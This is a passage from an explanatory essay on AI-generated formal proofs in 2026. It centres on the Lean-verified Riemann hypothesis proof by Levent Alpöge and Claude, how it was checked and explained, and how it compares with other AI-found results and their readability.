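The other 996 lines look much the same. Lean has a command called `decide` that proves finite claims by computation, and the kernel can check every line, after which the claim is certain. But the table doesn't show why four squares are always enough, and it doesn't cover 1,001.

In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every natural number is a sum of four squares. His proof uses an identity of Leonhard Euler's, which shows that if two numbers are sums of four squares, so is their product. For example, 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 + 0, and the identity gives 15 = 9 + 4 + 1 + 1. The number 1 is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, and every larger whole number is a prime or a product of primes, so it is enough to prove the theorem for primes. The prime 2 is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.

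For an odd prime p, let x and y run from 0 to (p − 1)/2. The numbers x² all leave different remainders when divided by p, and so do the numbers −1 − y². Each list has (p + 1)/2 entries, so together they have p + 1, but there are only p possible remainders. So some x² leaves the same remainder as some −1 − y², which means x² + y² + 1 is a multiple of p. Adding 0² makes it a sum of four squares. For p = 7, this gives 3² + 2² + 1² + 0² = 14, which is 2 × 7.

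The last step shrinks the multiple until it is p itself. If the multiple is even, the four numbers can be paired so that each pair is both odd or both even. Replacing each pair a, b with (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2 halves the sum of their squares. In the example, 3 and 1 become 2 and 1, while 2 and 0 become 1 and 1, so the total falls from 14 to 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. Odd multiples need a longer argument, which uses Euler's identity again.

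This proof covers all numbers at once, and it suggests asking whether the same is true of three squares. It is not, because 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 + 0 are sums of three squares but their product, 15, is not. Euler's identity has no counterpart for three squares.

The kernel would certify both proofs in the same way. Nobody could tell from the certificate whether a long AI proof was little more than an enormous table or contained an idea as good as Euler's identity.

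### Why formal proofs run longer

*Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) points out that a formal proof must include even the obvious steps, and that arguments that appeal to intuition can't be translated directly. For instance, the picture of a square growing by L-shaped borders would have to become a statement about k² + 2k + 1.

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn noticed that ordinary mathematics grew longer when people translated it into Automath, his early language for formal proofs. He thought the result might be 10 or 20 times as long, but that this "loss factor" stayed constant through a book. Freek Wiedijk's *The "de Bruijn factor"* measures it by dividing the compressed size of the formal text by the compressed size of the informal one. Compression reduces the effect of long names and blank space.

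Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) write in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* that a formal proof is typically 4 times as long as the original, and that a factor of 10 is not unusual. Their own formal proof was slightly shorter than the original paper, partly because they had already formalized the background theory. Proofs get longer when the library lacks the theory they need. One reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, a mathematical model of computers, and attributed them to bookkeeping.

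The factor can also vary a lot within one project. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), about 240 lines of written mathematics became 650 lines of Lean, but some arguments grew tenfold.

AI also makes formal proofs longer than they need to be. In March 2026, the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of about 500,000 lines on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and pruning later cut it to about 200,000. So the length of an AI's formal proof is a poor guide to how much there is to understand.

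### What autoformalization changed

Until recently people had to write all this code themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. Hales, who proved the conjecture, dates the change to the year after the summer of 2025. In September 2025 an AI formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. By May 2026 a group at Meta had used AI to formalize a large part of 26 textbooks. That September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days.

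Mathematicians can now use computers to verify ordinary papers too. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results.

People can now formalize a proof without learning it, and this is the change that bears most on Tao's warning. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) notes that many individuals and small teams have formalized theorems in much less time than they would have needed to understand the written proofs. People who formalized proofs by hand often learned something from the work. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson, who used no language models, found that rethinking the definitions and steps helped them understand the proof better.

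Even before AI took over the work, people had begun to check proofs without fully understanding them. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Johan Commelin led a team that formalized a proof about which its author, the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze, still had small doubts. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But people had still worked through every part and found simplifications along the way, whereas autoformalization can certify a proof without anyone doing that work.

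### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate does not identify the main idea of a proof. Some formal proofs are readable, and Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson wrote theirs so that the reader can always see what each step is meant to prove. But the kernel's rules don't require a proof to be readable or its result to be interesting. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Simons Foundation.

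Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians sharpen their mental pictures by trying to refute a claim and failing. Anyone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can't. Lean's kernel automatically checks for the errors a sceptic would look for, but this doesn't improve anyone's mental picture.

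A paper published alongside the Lean code may not supply the missing idea, because its argument may not be the one that Lean checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of a result that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They showed that the formal proof did not correspond to the written one. When the two differ, the written explanation can be wrong even if the theorem is certain.

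Credit is missing too. OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its October papers, which Friedman calls highly unusual. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed on Computational Complexity that researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. A time-stamp can help settle who finished first but not whose idea it was, because Lean code has to cite the theorems it uses but doesn't have to cite the people whose approach it follows.

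A formal proof partly shows how its results are linked. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem and used 29,500 of them. Lean can trace exactly which theorems depend on which others, but it doesn't distinguish them by importance. A number theorist would still have to work out which few are worth using on other problems.

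## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, two months after the Fermat proof and just under four months after Tao's lecture, Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no paper came with it. By the next day Lean's maintainers were confident that it was correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Number theorists faced the same sorting job as they had with the Fermat proof, but on a much larger scale.

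### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Around a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130. For a trillion, the estimate is too high by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. Both errors are well below the square root of x, which is 1,000 in the first case and a million in the second. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √x.

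Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and Euler had used this fact to rewrite the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. So the function contains information about primes even though the sum is defined without reference to them. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. The first of these is near 1/2 + 14.13i.

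Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave's height grows roughly like x raised to the real part of the zero. A zero with real part 3/4 would eventually cause errors on the scale of x^(3/4). When x is a trillion, that scale is a billion, compared with a million for a zero with real part 1/2.

Alpöge also proved a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function in which each term of the sum has a weight that depends on a remainder, as Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. When dividing by 4, for example, the weight is 1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3, and 0 for even numbers. The generalized hypothesis is about how evenly the primes are split among the possible remainders. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 11 leave remainder 1 and 13 leave remainder 3. If the hypothesis holds, the size of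 each group differs from its estimate by only about √x. The zeta function is the case where every weight is 1, so the generalized version includes the original.

### Why there was no paper

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and published the code in 14 parts. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the code found 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. A reader needs only two of the files to see what the code proves. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that one defines the four generalized statements and the other derives these and the original hypothesis from theorems in the remaining 175,185 files.

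A written version existed, but Alpöge said in his announcement that it was more than 250,000 pages long and that it would be inappropriate to post such a "massive unreadable travesty". He found that its Theorem 1 began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

Alpöge was also short of time. He had finished late on the previous Sunday night, and he published before he had mastered large parts of the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He wrote that he could not bear to wait any longer, and he mentioned a constraint on the timing that he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. The announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge expected people to draw the cynical conclusion about the timing and said it was false.

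The figure of 250,000 pages may be unreliable. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published in the magazine Futurism on 28 November, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted on X on Monday 23 November that it was a "joke". He found big numbers funny and, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, had deliberately made the text as long as he could. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages but names no source. Outsiders can't check either number without the text, but they can count the lines of code, so the figure of 17 million is much more reliable. Even 60,000 pages would take more than four years to read at 40 pages a day.

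### The checks

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the times of the checks he ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Lean's kernel had rechecked and accepted every file by about 18:17. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the full proof soon after 19:00, after running for less than 28 minutes.

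The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November and declared their "full confidence" in it. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, a file that contains only the raw proof. The communities ran their checkers on this export, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the checks.

The same day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he had run four more checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled. The five final theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file in a replay, and nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the five theorems and found no errors.

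Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so one Anthropic product helped examine the output of another. I would be more worried about this if the verdicts had come from Claude, but they came from the kernels, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the runs.

The communities' certification covers only the original hypothesis. Experts had already vetted its formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. The four generalized theorems use statements from Alpöge's own code, and as of 26 November the Lean groups had not certified them, Naru News noted. But Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five. Mathematicians also use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of functions, which this proof does not cover.

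There is some further evidence that the formal statement of the original hypothesis means what it should. In 1984 the French mathematician Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, which is above the limit of about 19,237, while those of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,878. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields Robin's claim, and that the combined result passed its own check. Readers can understand this claim without knowing about complex numbers, and a badly defined zeta function would probably not have led to it.

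### How the proof works

Alpöge described the mathematics only in fragments. Most of what other mathematicians know about it comes from people who worked backwards from the code, usually with the help of AI.

Part of the proof resembles a method that the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev used in the 1850s, which compares the size of a number with the primes that divide it. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, and 184,756 = 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides this number, so the product of those primes can't be larger than 184,756. The same argument works for any n and 2n. The number of ways to choose n things from 2n is always less than 4^n, so the product of the primes between n and 2n is also less than 4^n. This gives an upper limit, though not a very low one, on how many of those primes there can be.

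Alpöge traced another part of the proof to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found an elementary proof of a related statement about how many points a curve has in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point of the curve. The number of repetitions is called the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a smaller maximum number of points. For example, a polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero three times over at every point, the curve has at most four points.

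Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. If a polynomial has a triple zero at a point, its first two derivatives are also zero there, but a whole number such as 12 has no such derivatives.

Alpöge and Claude replaced Chebyshev's single whole number with large families of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that encode facts about whole numbers. An operation called a theta lift turns an automorphic form with one kind of symmetry into a form with another. They linked many theta lifts in a chain, and each link makes the forms more divisible by certain primes. This divisibility takes the place of multiplicity. Alpöge credited this idea to Claude, including how long to make the chain.

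The proof then estimates the size of these families in two ways. Let R be the amount by which a certain weighted sum over primes exceeds its expected value, and let m be the number of links in the chain. One argument shows that the size is at most H − mR, apart from some errors, where H is a huge main term. The other shows that it is at least H, again apart from some errors, for much the same reason that a positive whole number can't be less than 1. H cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. This leaves

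mR ≤ E,

where E contains all the errors.

A longer chain makes mR larger, but part of E grows with the square of m. Suppose that E is x + m², where the sum over primes runs up to x. Then R is at most x/m + m. For x = 10,000, this ceiling is 1,010 for a chain of either 10 or 1,000 links, but only 200 for a chain of 100 links. The ceiling is lowest when the chain has √x links. It is then 2√x, which is the size that the Riemann hypothesis requires. The real errors are far more complicated than x + m², but the actual chain also has about √x links.

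This limits only how far the sum can rise above its expected value, but that is enough, because a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make the sum swing further and further in both directions until it exceeded that limit. So no zero has real part greater than 1/2. The nontrivial zeros also come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so a zero with real part 0.3 would need a partner with real part 0.7. Therefore no nontrivial zero has real part less than 1/2 either.

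The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki mapped the whole argument in an online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He used the proof assistant Lean to check the last part separately, taking the ceiling as an assumption. Specialists in prime numbers will find this part familiar. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling, which requires most of the modern tools of number theory.

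In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges by sorting the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. Zador is a neuroscientist who produced the map automatically with Claude's help, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But they fit the impression of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who, Torres reported, saw most of the past 50 years of number theory in the argument.

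### The first attempts to explain it

Rubinstein published a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and it covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. The guide derives the hypothesis from the ceiling, which Rubinstein calls the main inequality, and two easier estimates. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so the main inequality remains unproved in the guide. The thirteen hypotheses reflect how much of the code Rubinstein had yet to turn into an argument people could follow, not gaps in the Lean proof.

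On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. One edition has about 300,000 lines and comes with a reading guide. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The shorter proof was also easier to check. On 22 November, some of the longest checks of the original were still running, and Kevin Buzzard was waiting for the result from comparator. Comparator checked the compact edition in five hours, and by 26 November all six kernels that Rubinstein ran had accepted it.

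Alpöge had predicted that the argument would shrink massively, and within a week it did. Formal proofs are usually 4 to 10 times as long as written ones. If that holds for the readable edition, a written proof would have 30,000 to 75,000 lines, or 600 to 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page. This is a rough guess, but a determined specialist could read a book of that length. I'm less sure that the proof would be surveyable, meaning that a person could take it in as a whole. Even the compact edition is nearly as long as the 100,000-line proofs that Tao talked about in Philadelphia.

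McBurnett listed several further attempts at the end of November. Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. The company Axiom had already extended the method to another version of the hypothesis, about whole families of number systems, though the result depends on three published theorems that Axiom did not formalize. Tao counts using a method on new problems as part of digestion, and Axiom's extension shows that this method can be reused, but it doesn't show that any person understands the method.

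On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. At Stanford, Tao had proposed measuring success by whether someone can give a talk about a result and take questions. It took eleven days for someone to give a talk about this proof. But the questions matter more than the talk, because a speaker can describe the steps of a proof without being able to explain why the hardest one works.

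### Masullo's 940-page draft

A few hours after Alpöge's release, a second claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared, this one in prose. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) and described it as "all human, with no AI". Vakil's colleague Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The two had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it. Masullo said the work reflected 12 years of effort, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

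According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Conrad said that Alpöge's announcement had left Vakil and Masullo with two unpalatable options, to release an unfinished paper or to let an AI company take the credit first. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they had found with various AI models.

The problems were serious enough that, for now, the draft isn't a proof. By 30 November about ninety people and their AI coding agents had translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett wrote. An author can often repair such errors, but the group also showed that the whole claim rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo would have to prove that step some other way, which would be as hard as proving the hypothesis from scratch. Conrad described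 the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", and Masullo himself considered it far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Masullo wrote his draft for people to read, and it is at least 60 times shorter than Alpöge's unpublished text. An expert could follow it closely enough to give extensive feedback and still consider it promising after months of work. With Alpöge's proof, mathematicians knew within a day that the theorem was true but had hardly begun to follow the argument. Most would presumably still choose the correct proof. But they were used to learning whether a proof was correct and how it worked at the same time, because checking it meant following the argument. Conrad learned how Masullo's argument was supposed to work during the months he spent checking it, whereas nobody had to learn anything about Alpöge's argument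 to check it.

### How closely the case fits the warning

Tao had warned of a major result with a verified proof that no human can understand and explain. The Riemann hypothesis is certainly a major result. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called it arguably the most prestigious classical open problem in mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, pointed out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the "if", and mathematicians can use them without understanding Alpöge's proof.

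The result is also proved and verified, at least by the standard mathematicians normally apply when they use Lean. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, denies that something people can't understand is a proof at all. Their objection is about what counts as a proof, not about whether this one contains an error.

When Alpöge released the proof in November, nobody could explain it. The warning therefore came true in its weaker sense, that nobody has explained the result yet. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put this one last. From a first look, he thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of theorems and conjectures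 that connects number theory with automorphic forms. He expected digestion to be slow, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

This differs from the case Tao described in July, in which even the people who typed the prompts might not understand the output. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, supplied the starting idea, and intends to write the argument up properly and give talks about it. But he admitted that he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms used in the later steps, and for some of those steps he paraphrased Claude's summary. Mathematicians can ask him where the idea came from, but he, like them, is still learning the hardest steps.

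On 24 November Buzzard told The Register, in a remark McBurnett quotes, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". By the end of the month people could say what the main inequality is, why it implies the hypothesis, and roughly how chains of theta lifts produce it. The longer written accounts still relied on the code for some steps in proving that inequality. I therefore think Buzzard's remark still holds for the most important part of the proof, although much less of the proof is obscure than on the first day. The stronger reading of the warning, that no human could ever explain such a proof, already looks doubtful after two weeks of work.

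In October, Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and he predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, Zador reports. The proof came five weeks later. Only a week before its release, forecasters had put the date at 2035, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Tao was right that an unexplained major proof was close, but he greatly underestimated what AI could already solve. In March he had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody has found a new type of mathematics in the proof so far, but the link between Stepanov's method and long chains of theta lifts may turn out to be the new connection.

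## Which other AI proofs people could follow

The Riemann proof may be the hardest AI proof of 2026 to read, so it isn't typical. Some of the others fit on a few pages, and specialists could explain them almost at once.

### Four proofs that people could follow

In the spring, an American amateur named Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Erdős problem 1196, which mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. The model produced a correct proof less than a page long, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Jared Lichtman, an expert on this kind of problem, called it "a Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs.

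The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each set has a sum, found by adding 1/(a × ln a) for every member a. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether this sum is always at most slightly more than 1 when all the members are very large.

You can see why this is true by imagining water running from each number down to its smaller divisors. The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, and ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 12, so 12 can send 28% of its water to 6 (dividing by 2), 28% to 3 (dividing by 4) and 44% to 4 (dividing by 3). If every large number n carries 1/(n × ln n) units of water, the inflow from its multiples almost exactly matches the outflow. The total running down past any high level is about one unit. Water only moves from a number to one of its divisors, so no drop can pass through two members of a primitive set. Together,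 the members therefore carry at most about one unit, which is what Erdős wanted to know.

Number theorists have split up ln n this way for more than a century. But since Erdős, they had started by translating the problem into probability, and the model skipped that step.

In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. Each point deep inside a grid has 4 others at distance 1, 12 at distance 5 and 36 at distance 65, and you can scale the grid so that any one of these distances becomes one unit. Larger grids have distances with more neighbours, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

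OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that beats the grid by a fixed power of n. The points of a grid correspond to the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers, and the model replaced these with richer number systems from algebraic number theory. Mathematicians including Thomas Bloom explained the result in a companion paper, which the blogger Alberto quotes. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, one of the experts who reviewed the result, had once tried to disprove the conjecture himself. So people learned that Erdős was wrong, and also that a question about dots on paper is partly about number theory.

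In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. The previous record was 41.6%, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of them lie there. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again and mostly sent encouragement while about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half.

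The paper was about 35 pages long and came with a Lean proof. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied it and wrote a shorter version for experts. Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, outside specialists on these zeros, examined it at short notice. Goldston had co-written some of the work the proof builds on.

The central trick is to count things without seeing each one. Suppose the numbers in a hidden list add up to 4 and their squares add up to 10. At least two of the numbers must be positive, because a single positive number would have to be 4 or more, and its square alone would be at least 16. In Claude's proof, zeros on the line contribute positive quantities and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Estimates of the sum of these quantities and the sum of their squares set a minimum for how many are positive. Claude's contribution was to see that ingredients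 from other people's papers, including one from 2000, fit together.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the August theorem brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis no closer. In November the Riemann proof raised the share of zeros known to be on the line to 100%, which made the August result obsolete, but the August proof still gives a better explanation of why most of the zeros are there.

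The invariant subspace problem is the most useful comparison, because it was both famous and decades old. It concerns infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator turns each list into another in a linear way, and it is bounded if it never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. One example is the shift, which turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …). Lists that begin with 0 stay within their own group when you shift them, so they form an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every bounded operator has such a subspace, apart from the trivial ones that contain everything or only the zero list. (The subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences.)

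Some of the best specialists expected the answer to the invariant subspace problem to be yes. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 but withdrew it after a gap came to light within days, and that Per Enflo claimed another in 2023. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that proves the answer is no.

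Claude built the operator from finite blocks that turn everything into zero when applied enough times, much as a shift on three numbers turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a), then (0, 0, 0). Each block has invariant subspaces. Claude linked copies of the same block with small disturbances, used larger and larger blocks, and took the limit. The paper then shows that assuming the limit has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

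Claude found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, then worked with Claude to improve the writing. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within four days of the release. The Lean version has 3,753 lines, while the first Riemann proof had more than 4,000 times as many.

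### Navier–Stokes

The Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how that could happen. If a speed starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, it reaches 2 after half a second, 10 after nine-tenths of a second, and infinity after one second. A real fluid is harder to analyze because its viscosity works against this growth.

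On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that a breakdown can occur, in both written and Lean versions, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize it, according to an account quoted by Willison in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

Four days after the announcement, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) wrote in *After Math* that it was unclear whether the result had given mathematicians the understanding they want from a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the written argument was not the one Lean had checked.

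Specialists had a head start. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns in related equations, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been extending that work with the help of AI. But expertise didn't make machine-written proofs on the subject pleasant to read. In August, Alpöge sent Buckmaster an AI proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and Buckmaster found it horrendous. They had verified it in Lean by 22 August, but more than two weeks later he was still unhappy with the write-up.

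By November, people had made more progress. Tao ranked two results as better digested than the Riemann proof, both about fluids that no outside force is pushing. The subject is evidently hard but not impossible to explain.

### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. There are too many papers for one verdict on their readability, but two of the most important show what readers had to deal with.

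One proof establishes the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8), compared with √x under the full hypothesis. Before this, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered such a result complete science fiction. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for it, in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

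The paper is 199 pages long, which is demanding but within the range of what specialists read. Leech and colleagues note that it describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari published a short digest of this and some other results within two days, and a follow-up paper appeared before the end of the week. This is much closer to how major theorems are usually received than the response to the Riemann proof was. But the Riemann proof overtook the paper six weeks later, so specialists had less reason to work through all of it.

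The other paper settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. (The equation y² = x³ − 2 has one, x = 3 and y = 5.) The paper is only 62 pages long, but it depends on two other new papers from the same release, so a reader who wants to be sure of the result has to trust or learn those too. Human mathematicians also build on recent work, but they can usually ask its authors about it, and other mathematicians may already have tested it in seminars.

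The release also shows how different checking a proof is from understanding it. McBurnett downloaded and checked every formal proof that OpenAI provided, but didn't claim to understand any of them. Roman Sauer recognized his own favourite trick in two of the solutions overnight.

### Two results in optimization

On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming means finding the best choice under limits, such as a factory's supply of labour and materials. The possible choices form a many-sided solid, usually in many dimensions, and the best one is at a corner.

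OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a solid with flat faces. On a cube, for example, three edges are enough. The other result is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The classic simplex method for linear programming moves from corner to corner along the edges. If some corners are very far apart, no rule for choosing the next edge can make that path short from every starting point, so an algorithm that is always efficient has to use a different method.

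A person can see this connection without reading either proof. Lean accepted the Hirsch disproof, which settles whether it is correct but doesn't show how readable it is. It is too early to judge how readable either proof is.

### What the readable proofs have in common

| Result | Type | Length | First explanation | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | General proof | Under a page | The proof itself | The detour through probability was unnecessary |
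| Unit distance conjecture | Counterexample | A research paper | Companion paper by mathematicians | Richer number systems beat the square grid |
| Zeros on the line | General proof | About 35 pages | Short note by two Anthropic mathematicians | Several known results fit together |
| Invariant subspaces | Counterexample | 5 pages | Badea, within four days | How to link blocks so that no invariant subspace survives |
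| Navier–Stokes | Counterexample | A paper and a different Lean proof | Still incomplete after four days | Smooth flows can break down |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | General proof | 199 pages | Calegari's digest, within two days | Two methods of comparison can work together |
| Other October results | Mostly general proofs | Varies | Individual specialists, for some of them | Some old tricks work in new places |

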